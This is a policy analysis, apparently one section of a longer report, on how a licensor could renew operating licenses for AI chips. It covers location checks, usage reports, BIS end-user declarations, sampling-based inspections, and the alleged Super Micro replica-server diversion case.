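The chip industry has argued that the technique is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In an earlier letter, the association and other industry groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that delay-based methods are complex and often unreliable for finding precise locations. It also argued that accurate locations can be hard to interpret, because a chip in Singapore might belong to a Google or Microsoft cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

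Supporters reply that Nvidia has accepted that the technique can work. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the tracking requirement, quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop," and points to the H100 prototypes. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in private discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

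Even supporters give widely different estimates of how long deployment would take. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible but allow two to four years.

Calling location verification "infeasible" is hard to defend now that Nvidia requires some of its own customers to use location software. "Untested" is a stronger objection, especially to licensing. A tracking system that occasionally places a compliant chip in the wrong country wastes some of an investigator's time, but the same error would shut the chip down if a licensor relied on the reading. Neither Foster's account nor the CAIS Action Fund's reply gives the rate at which compliant chips would fail the location check.

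CSET supports delay-based checks backed by physical inspections as the most robust approach available, but believes their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. A licensor could use such a trial to measure how often checks fail at sites where inspectors have already confirmed that the chips are present. The design note likewise proposes thoroughly validating the system's accuracy and security before letting failed checks slow or disable chips.

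## Usage reports

A usage report records how much computing each of an operator's chips did and for which customers. A location check can show that a chip is in an approved building, but the licensor needs usage reports to learn whether anyone is using the chip and who is paying for that use.

### Who vouches for the figures

Petrie's chips already count clock cycles, because each chip has to detect when its allowance runs out. If the chip signs the count with its secret key, the operator can't alter the count on its way to the licensor. The count covers only a single chip, though, and doesn't identify a customer.

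The operator's own logs are much more detailed. A data center's scheduling software can record which customer had which chips and for how long, and its monitoring software can record how busy the chips were and how much power they drew. But the operator could edit these logs.

Billing records show how many chip-hours each customer paid for. The cloud provider, often the same company as the operator, writes these too. But a false bill is harder to sustain than a false log, because the customer has a copy and the payment passes through a bank. The main gap is work that a company does for itself, which may not produce a bill. This matters because the five largest owners of AI computing power all run their own AI products.

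Even a signed counter can be wrong. Petrie warned that an attacker might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signals. He suggested comparing several readings, perhaps from different clocks on the same chip, and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. A faulty clock on an honest operator's chip would also cause the allowance to be discarded, and the operator would need a new license file in the middle of the quarter.

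### From chip-hours to operations

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits," in which a cloud provider calculates how much computing each customer used:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The operations are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI computing. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that peak it reached.

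Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H200s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Nvidia's published specifications imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. If utilization was 40 percent, the customer used

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

An auditor can check the time and the number of chips against the bill, which should show 720,000 chip-hours. The peak speed and the utilization are easier to dispute. Nvidia also advertises a peak twice as high for calculations that skip zeros in a regular pattern, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed again. If two honest operators assumed the same utilization but chose different peaks, their totals could differ by a factor of four. The licensor would have to specify one peak for each model of chip.

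Cloud providers may not know how heavily customers use their chips, so Avellar and Grunewald would let them estimate operations from power consumption or from billed hours multiplied by a default utilization. If the default were 40 percent and a customer's utilization were 55 percent, the second method would miss more than a quarter of the operations. It would also count operations that never happened if a customer left its chips idle.

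A licensor might still do better to apply one default to everyone. The total would then be chip-hours weighted by the speed of each chip model. That is a cruder measure of computing, but an auditor could check it entirely from the bills and the list of chips.

The chip's counter helps mainly with the active seconds. Thirty days at 1.5 billion cycles a second is about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or nearly four of Petrie's sample licenses. The count would be the same whether the chip was training a model or waiting for data at the same clock speed.

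### Unused licenses

To keep operators from stockpiling licenses, Petrie would have each chip sign a statement showing which licenses it has used. The statement would need only the number of the latest one, because license numbers can only go up. A chip that has loaded number 13 can never load numbers 1 to 12, even if it skipped some of them.

Suppose the licensor has issued 13 files to a chip and the chip attests that the last one it loaded was number 9. The operator may still hold four usable files, enough for about 31 days of computing at the size of Petrie's sample. The licensor can deduct those four from the next batch without needing to know whether the operator was hoarding them or had kept the chip as a spare.

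A chip's record of used licenses gives only an upper limit on how many cycles it has run. The chip records the license number when it loads the file, and a power cut may erase the rest of the allowance. If a chip has loaded twelve sample licenses and has 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles left on the last one, it ran for at most 11.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about 90 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

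The same record can show interruptions. A chip that needs a second quarterly license after six weeks has probably lost power, which is a reason to repeat the location check.

### Comparing usage with the declared chips

A site with 2,500 chips can supply at most about 5.5 million chip-hours in a quarter. If the operator bills its customers for 6 million, either it has chips that aren't in the registry or its accounts are wrong.

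Low usage is harder to interpret. A site that bills 4 million chip-hours could be missing nearly 700 chips, but weak demand is a more likely explanation. If only 25 chips were missing, the maximum would fall by 1 percent, which nobody would notice amid a cloud business's normal changes in demand.

Comparing the records chip by chip reveals more. If a chip's signed counter shows that it ran all quarter but the operator's logs don't assign it to any customer or internal project, then either someone is deliberately hiding its use or the logs are incomplete. For the example fleet, a computer would have to match 5 million counter readings with the logs every quarter, which is easy if every operator submits the records in the same format but very laborious otherwise.

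Usage reports could also show whether a customer has passed a limit. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the total work a customer does over a period from the computing power available to it at one moment. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days gets the same total as one that rents 250 chips for 120 days, but has four times as much computing power while renting. A rule about large training runs would probably limit the total, while a rule about what cloud companies may provide could limit the computing power.

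With either kind of limit, a customer could avoid attention by renting from several companies at once. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. A licensor that received reports from all 400 operators in the example could add up each customer's usage itself, if the operators all identified the customer the same way.

### What data centers already owe the US government

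Some foreign data centers already have to submit a kind of usage report. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, the US government approves a data center in advance, and exporters can then ship controlled chips to it without applying for a separate license. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule that created the program, requires approved data centers to report twice a year. As appropriate, each report must include:

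- the current inventory of chips and other eligible items received
- the dates they arrived and who received them
- a description of how the data center is using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of each one's utilization

An applicant also has to submit a technology control plan that describes how much computing the applicant's various end uses require. A licensor could compare later usage with that plan. BIS can review the records on site and attach conditions to an approval, such as a ban on providing computing power above a set threshold to entities of concern. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports as current obligations.

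These reports cover much of what a renewal would need, but they would be awkward to use at scale. The rule requires descriptions without prescribing a unit or formula, so one data center could report operations while another wrote a paragraph about its busiest customers. An official can read a few such descriptions, and BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, but the example fleet would generate 8,000 site reports a year.

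The timing is also wrong for quarterly renewals. The report for January through June is due on July 15, and the one for July through December is due on January 15. A licensor deciding renewals on April 1 would have figures only through December 31. On July 1 it would have the same figures, by then six months old. The licensor would need quarterly reports due shortly before each decision.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

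Until recently, US export controls did not stop foreign data centers from renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 greatly narrows this freedom. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies when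 a data center starts providing such a service after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license if they want to continue.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the H200, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. This is consistent with an earlier rule, in which BIS listed the H200 as an example of a chip scoring below 21,000. A data center would exceed the limit with about 760 H200s, or 30 percent of a typical site in the example fleet.

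Splitting the chips among several buildings won't necessarily keep an operator under the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Four linked sites, each with 200 H200s for Chinese customers, would together exceed the limit.

The score measures capacity, so to tell whether a data center had passed the limit, the operator would need to know how many chips of each model its covered customers could use at the same time. It could get this from its allocation logs, but not from a chip's cycle counter or the total number of operations a customer performed.

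The rule requires data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, but BIS's summary doesn't mention regular usage reports. The summary does describe a reporting condition in a separate part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement if certain reports are made, and Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must make them. A data center that rents to Chinese companies would still be wise to keep good usage records, since without them it could hardly know whether it needed a license.

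### The purpose of the work

Usage figures show very little about what the computing was for. The total of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the earlier example could have come from training a language model, answering customers' questions with an existing one, or simulating the weather. A thousand chips running steadily for a month may suggest a training run, but not what the model will do.

The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H200s in Malaysia, the data center needs a license if the retailer is training a general-purpose model but not if it is recommending products. The usage report would look much the same in both cases, so the operator would have to rely on what the customer declared or look more closely at the work.

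Avellar and Grunewald point out a more serious limitation: some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not require an exceptionally large amount of computing. A customer could stay far below any plausible reporting threshold while doing something the licensor would urgently want to stop. Usage reports are therefore more useful for finding large, unauthorized AI developers than small groups with dangerous aims.

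### Trade secrets and customer privacy

Operators have good reasons to be careful with these records. A competitor could use detailed logs to work out when an AI company began a large training run and how many chips it was using. A cloud provider's customer list and spare capacity are also commercially sensitive. Avellar and Grunewald rate their audits as "relatively invasive." The 2024 rule lets applicants leave out their customer lists if the law prohibits disclosure or other exceptional circumstances apply.

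Petrie thought chip owners would probably rather report occasionally than let regulators monitor and control their chips remotely. That seems right for cycle counts, which reveal little about a business. Customer records are more sensitive, and a licensor would need them to enforce limits on customers.

Avellar and Grunewald would reduce the intrusion by auditing usage only for customers above a threshold of GPU-hours per quarter, in places with a high risk of prohibited uses. They don't propose a threshold. The example fleet can supply about 11 billion chip-hours a quarter, so no more than 22,000 customers could reach a threshold of 500,000, which equals about 230 chips running constantly. The real number would be far lower, because the largest customers use many times that amount. But some customers would have a reason to split their work among several accounts, each just below the threshold.

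Operators could also report how many operations each large customer used without revealing the customer's code, data or models. This protects the most valuable secrets, though a sudden hundredfold increase in one company's total would still interest its competitors. A database of every large customer's usage would be an attractive target for thieves.

An independent auditor could keep most of this information from the licensor. The auditor would read the logs and bills, then report only whether they matched and which customers had passed a limit. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit such auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Someone would also have to combine the figures from different operators, or a customer could stay under the limit at each of three cloud companies while exceeding it in total.

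Auditors could check a random tenth of the 8,000 site reports each year, which would mean 800 audits. An operator that falsified one site's reports all year would have about a 34 percent chance of having at least one false report audited. If it falsified the reports for five sites, the chance would be about 88 percent.

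## End-user declarations

An end-user declaration is a signed promise about which company runs the chips, who owns that company, where the chips are and what they are for. A licensor needs it mainly to learn what the chips are for, which usage reports can't establish.

Some statements in a declaration describe facts as of the day of signing, such as the names of the shareholders and the size of their stakes. The licensor can check these immediately against a company register. Other statements are commitments, such as a promise not to rent chips to a military customer, which an operator can sign in good faith and later break. The signature establishes who is responsible if a statement is untrue, but the licensor has to use the rest of the renewal file to find out whether the operator kept its commitments.

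According to Avellar and Grunewald, a thorough check of a chip buyer would collect the company's legal name, registration number and address; its corporate structure and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it); its directors and top executives; the sites that will hold the chips; the intended use; and a statement that the use is not military or related to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters typically collect less than this today, and only some compare the answers with a local business registry.

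### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

US law already requires a long set of promises for one group of AI chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these sales. Since January 15, 2026, it has decided case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it ships directly from the United States. The exporter must also supply nine "certifications," some of which are really data or descriptions:

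1. The number of units already shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and the chip's performance figures.
2. Evidence that the exports won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
3. Evidence that China and Macau will receive, in total computing performance, no more than half of what US customers have received of the same product.
4. Confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no restricted party is involved in the sale or will get remote access.
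5. A description of how the recipient checks its own customers to prevent forbidden remote use.
6. A list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
7. If the recipient rents out computing, confirmation that it won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give restricted parties remote access to them.
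8. A description of physical security at the recipient's site.
9. Confirmation that an independent US laboratory will check every shipment before export. The laboratory can test a sample.

An application that includes neither these certifications nor a commitment to submit them before export is again subject to the presumption of denial. BIS also commits to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the relevant parts, using any method it considers appropriate.

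A renewal declaration would mainly cover the five certifications that concern the recipient, because its customers, its security and the uses of its chips can all change after delivery. The licensor would have no reason to ask again about American supply, the 50 percent cap or laboratory tests, which concern the product and the sale.

The exporter signs the certifications, but much of the information in them comes from the recipient. Nvidia, for example, can't know firsthand who will log in to a data center in Shenzhen. Loveless (2026), in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, warns that an inaccurate certification could expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, especially where defense contracts are involved. That gives an American exporter a reason to be careful. An operating license would have the operator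 sign directly, but many operators would be foreign companies with less to fear from American courts.

BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year. It estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, so the 8,000 site renewals in the example fleet would take operators about 4,000 hours a year. The total would surely be higher if each site had to describe its security and list its remote users from scratch.

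Under its new policy toward these chips, BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped." In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

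It is less clear how carefully officials read the certifications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressured staff to speed up approvals. A licensor could face similar pressure every quarter, with the added argument that a late decision would stop chips already in use.

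### What changes at renewal

Since the same operators would file declarations every quarter, the licensor could ask only for changes since the last one. An operator with five sites might file one statement about the company and a short one for each site, and in most quarters it would have little to add.

A busy employee may tick "no change" without checking. The licensor could make this less likely by including the previous answers in the question. "Are these two companies, with 31 and 24 percent, still your only large shareholders?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Has your ownership changed?" A full declaration once a year, signed by a named executive, would catch some of what the short forms miss.

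Repeated declarations also let the licensor compare each one with the last. Software could flag a new director, a new address, or a shareholder whose stake has grown from 24 to 49 percent in a year. It could also compare what different operators declare about the same customer. A customer that tells one cloud company it forecasts the weather and another that it trains language models may do both, but someone should ask. Most changes will be innocent, and a fast-growing neocloud that reports no changes for three years is more suspicious than one that reports several.

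The licensor can also punish a false declaration by withholding the next license file, which doesn't require a foreign court's help. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export law lets BIS impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but arresting anyone abroad requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and extradition.

Such a severe penalty might discourage operators from correcting honest mistakes. An operator that discovers in May that its April declaration left out a shareholder shouldn't have to choose between staying silent and losing 2,500 chips. US export rules already have a procedure for companies to disclose their own violations, and a licensor would need something similar, with a much milder response to errors that operators report promptly.

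### Checking names, owners and lines of business

The easiest check compares the names in the declaration with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald would screen buyers against the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and four BIS lists: the Entity List (foreign parties subject to special license requirements), the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. If each of the 400 operators in the example named 25 owners, directors and executives, the licensor would have 10,000 names to screen. Software could do this every night, but it would produce false matches for people who share a name with someone on a list. The check mostly catches restricted parties that apply under their own names.

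Finding the beneficial owners is harder, because the licensor may have to follow a chain of companies through several countries. It may also have to add separate holdings together. In September 2025, BIS published a rule, now suspended, on affiliates of companies on the Entity List. As BIS later summarized it, a company became restricted if listed companies owned at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, "individually or in the aggregate." An operator owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would have been restricted, because their combined share was 55 percent.

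Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50 percent of an operator, the listed company's share of the operator is only 30 percent. The operator is still restricted, because the holding company is restricted and owns half of it. A declaration that named only shareholders with a direct stake would omit the listed company.

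A separate test in US chip rules depends on where a company's "ultimate parent" has its headquarters. *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that the phrase has raised the question of whether a company can have several ultimate parents. For an operator owned half by a Malaysian fund and half by a Chinese company, the answer could decide whether its chips keep running. The licensor should probably ask for every significant owner and the percentage each holds, then apply the legal test itself rather than leave 400 operators to interpret the phrase separately.

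Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of enhanced customer checks, which combine list screening with ownership tracing, as "medium". By "medium" they mean that the checks give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor can evade them. They recommend commercial platforms that search company filings automatically, but warn that these may miss a well-hidden owner if their data is incomplete or outdated.

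The authors give a lower rating, "low," to comparing the declared purpose with the customer's line of business. This means that the check can flag problems, but a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. An auditor would use registry filings, annual reports and financial statements to judge whether the company plausibly needs the computing it uses. For instance, a biological research laboratory with unusually high usage might deserve a closer look. Both ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results.

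The line-of-business check is also weak for license renewals because many operators are cloud companies, and "cloud services" is a truthful answer that reveals almost nothing about what the chips are used for. The licensor would have to ask these operators about their large customers, and would receive the customers' declarations secondhand. The check would be most useful for operators that use their chips for their own work, such as banks or universities, where a large, unexplained increase in usage would stand out.

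### A buyer acquired in the middle of a term

Suppose a Chinese company buys an operator in Thailand one week after the licensor has renewed the operator's licenses. The declaration was accurate when the operator signed it, but the new owner gets twelve weeks of computing that the licensor never considered. If acquisitions happen at random times, new owners get an average of about six and a half weeks before the next renewal.

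The gap can be much longer under export licensing, because an exporter normally checks the buyer before shipment. Avellar and Grunewald consider enhanced customer checks a good preventive screen but say they can't serve as ongoing monitoring. Quarterly renewal would at least repeat the checks. The licensor could close most of the remaining gap by requiring notice before a change of control and releasing license files in weekly installments.

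Recent law has moved in a similar direction for changes in an operator's customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote computing covers a data center that later starts serving Chinese companies, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS also expects data centers to investigate whether people in China or other arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Because customers can sign up and leave at any time, a licensor would probably have to deal with more mid-term changes from them than from the 400 operators.

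### Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can accurately declare a Malaysian address, local directors and a real data center, but the important fact is that its parent is Chinese. In November 2023, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to such subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls, moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

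BIS answered a year later, on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the requirement had remained in force, but told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice," they did not need to stop using the chips they already had.

Nobody seems to know how many chips this concerns. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that Chinese-owned subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, calls the number "untold." FDD objected that the guidance set no new due diligence requirements for chip producers, and urged the Commerce Department to begin revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they had bought unlawfully.

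Operating licenses would make that technically possible, but they would also require the licensor to approve or refuse the existing chips at the next renewal, whereas BIS could leave them alone by doing nothing further. If 250,000 of the example fleet's chips belonged to such subsidiaries, the decision would affect 100 typical sites, some run by companies that had believed their purchases were legal. One reasonable compromise would be to renew the licenses once more and announce that the next renewal would require a new approval. That would give about as much notice as the November rule gave data centers already serving Chinese companies.

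### A shell company with correct papers

A company set up to hide the real buyer can have a valid registration, a plausible business plan and directors who are not on any blacklist. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, Wise Road. The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble servers containing H200s. The case suggests that even a system with nine certifications can approve a company despite warning signs that a visit to its office would have revealed.

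Other buyers use false papers. Loveless describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which the Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million of Nvidia GPUs to China. The smugglers relied on falsified end-user certificates and sent goods through places such as Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore.

Requiring declarations more often doesn't help much against a competent shell company, which can submit the same plausible declaration every quarter. Avellar and Grunewald expect sophisticated actors to create or buy front companies whose stated business would justify heavy computing. To detect them, the licensor would need evidence from outside the declaration, such as a customer's payments from an unrelated company or an inspector finding no staff at the address.

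Once the licensor finds the deception, though, it has an advantage over an export agency. The owners of a shell company can close it and start another, leaving nobody to fine, but they can't easily replace the chips. The registry lists each chip's identity, so a new company applying for licenses for the same chips would have to explain how it got them.

### Lists that change overnight

An honest operator's status can change quickly. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the affiliates rule, was published in the Federal Register on September 30, 2025, but took effect on September 29. A company with a listed majority shareholder could therefore become restricted the day before the rule was published, even if the company itself was not on any list. BIS can do this because US export control law lets it change these rules without advance notice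 or public comment.

The reversal was almost as abrupt. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) reports that the Treasury Secretary announced a one-year suspension in a television interview on October 30, and that the White House followed with a one-sentence fact sheet two days later. The suspension began on November 10, after the rule had been in effect for six weeks.

If the example fleet's renewal dates were spread evenly over each quarter, about 920 of the 2,000 sites would have come up for renewal in those six weeks. Two operators with the same listed shareholder could have received opposite decisions because one had a renewal date in October and the other in late November. A licensor could avoid some of this by giving newly restricted operators an extension of perhaps two or four weeks, unless there was evidence of an urgent threat, but a company that was dangerous would get the extension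 too.

Good declarations would at least show the licensor whom a rule change affected. If it already held ownership percentages for all 400 operators, it could apply a new threshold in minutes. It would have to send 400 new questionnaires while licenses were running out if it had asked only whether each operator complied with the old rule.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension only until January 10, 2027, so the problem may soon return. A licensor issuing quarterly licenses on January 1 would have to decide whether to apply a suspended rule that might be in force for most of the term. Weekly installments would let it renew sites' licenses under the current rule and reconsider on January 10.

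## Inspection results

The licensor can collect the rest of the renewal file remotely, but an inspection can fill gaps in that evidence. If a location check can't tell two neighboring data centers apart, an inspector can visit the right one and look for the chips. An inspector can also find chips that are missing from the registry and so would never receive a location challenge.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors may want to verify that nobody has tampered with AI chips, including any location-tracking features. He adds that inspection results should match usage reports. For instance, an inspector could read the cycle counters on a few chips directly. If the operator reported that a chip ran all quarter but its counter has barely increased, either the report or the counter is wrong.

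Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors without a list of serial numbers can still notice when a building couldn't hold the chips it is supposed to have. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 2,500 of them need 1.75 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than a warehouse's ordinary electricity supply can provide.

A visit covers only one day, though, and an operator could move a rack the next morning.

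### How the result enters the renewal file

BIS gives each of its end-use checks one of three ratings: favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" covers several quite different situations. The company may have refused to cooperate, or the officer may have been unable to find it or to work out what happened to the goods. A licensor whose decision could stop 2,500 chips should separate an operator's refusal from a visit that failed for other reasons. Four results would be enough:

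| Result | What it means | Effect on the next renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Every sampled chip was present, working and unaltered | Supports renewal until the result is too old |
| Discrepancy | A sampled chip was missing, fake or altered, or inspectors found unregistered chips | Withhold files from the affected chips and check more |
| Refused | The operator kept inspectors out or blocked part of the check | No renewal until the operator lets them in |
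| Not inspected | No recent visit, through no fault of the operator | Decide on the rest of the file |

If a foreign government blocks a visit, the result should be "not inspected." An operator that postpones the same visit three times has in effect refused it.

If each site has one inspection and four renewals a year, 6,000 of the example fleet's 8,000 site renewals would rely on an older inspection result or none at all. The file should therefore show the date of the last inspection and how many chips the inspectors tested. A check of 59 chips nine months ago is much weaker evidence than a check of 300 last week.

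Inspectors need to describe each discrepancy as well as label it. At three repairs per site per quarter, they will often find a replacement chip that the operator hasn't registered yet, which is a much smaller problem than a fake server.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can test a random sample instead of all 2,500 chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>sample size</sup>

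If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of being present. The chance that all 59 chips in a sample are present is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 5 percent, so a sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of including a missing chip. If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need to sample about 300 chips for the same chance of detection.

The formula slightly overstates how many chips inspectors need to test, because it allows them to pick the same chip twice. Without repeats, about 280 chips would be enough at a 2,500-chip site with 1 percent missing. But to have a 95 percent chance of catching even a single missing chip, inspectors would still have to test 2,375 chips, or 95 percent of the site.

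A clean result also does not rule out missing chips. A site with 25 chips missing would pass a 59-chip inspection about 55 percent of the time. If one of the 59 is missing, the best estimate is that about 42 are missing from the whole site, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to more than 200. The licensor should then test more chips before deciding how serious the problem is.

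The inspectors must choose the sample from the registry, because testing 59 chips from the racks would not reveal that others are missing. They should also keep the selection secret until they arrive, or the operator could borrow or bring back the selected chips. A second, smaller sample taken from the racks and checked against the registry would help find unregistered chips.

How the sample is spread among the servers also matters. Many AI servers hold eight chips, and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. Suppose three of a site's roughly 312 servers are missing, about 1 percent of its chips. If inspectors save time by testing all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they test 304 chips but have only a 32 percent chance of picking a missing server. Testing one chip in each of about 200 servers would give them a 95 percent chance.

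The sample needed to detect a given percentage loss hardly depends on the size of the site. At a data center with 100,000 chips, a sample of 59 would still be enough to detect a 5 percent loss, but that loss would be 5,000 chips. Detecting 25 missing chips there would take a sample of more than 11,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, plans around an absolute amount called a "significant quantity," which for plutonium is 8 kg. A licensor could likewise decide how many missing chips would be dangerous, then calculate the sample needed at each site to detect that many.

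### The Super Micro case

The formula assumes that inspectors notice when a chip is missing. The replica servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to keep inspectors from noticing.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company then allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

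As the buyer's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space.

Before an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China.

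Some of the replicas were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The Justice Department says surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The case against the other two, Liaw and Chang, is unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

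If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped in August, because the auditors had apparently already counted more than 2,000 servers. If 5 percent of the chips are replaced and inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of recognizing each replica, a sample of 59 would detect the fraud 78 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. If inspectors can't recognize replicas at all, no sample of any size would detect it.

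### Testing chips that are switched on

A better test is to switch the chip on and ask it to attest, which a replica can't do without the original chip's key. An inspector could proceed as follows:

1. The inspector picks a chip's identity from the registry, and the operator's staff show where it is.
2. The inspector disconnects the server from outside networks and connects a laptop to it.
3. The laptop sends the chip a challenge to sign, as in a location check, and verifies the reply.

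Disconnecting the server from the network prevents a more sophisticated replica from forwarding the challenge to the real chip in China and returning its signed reply. Where disconnection isn't practical, the inspector could time the reply, because a chip 2,500 km away would take at least 25 milliseconds longer to answer over optical fiber.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation. They acknowledge that attestation takes more time and resources. It could also be disruptive, since 59 randomly chosen chips would typically sit in about 54 different servers, and stopping one server may interrupt a training run that uses hundreds. The licensor could tell the operator when the test will happen without saying which chips it will involve.

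The other recommendations are also based on the case. Operators would name their representatives in advance, and inspectors would check those people's credentials on arrival. Inspectors would examine labels for tampering, take photographs marked with the time and place, and upload them with the report.

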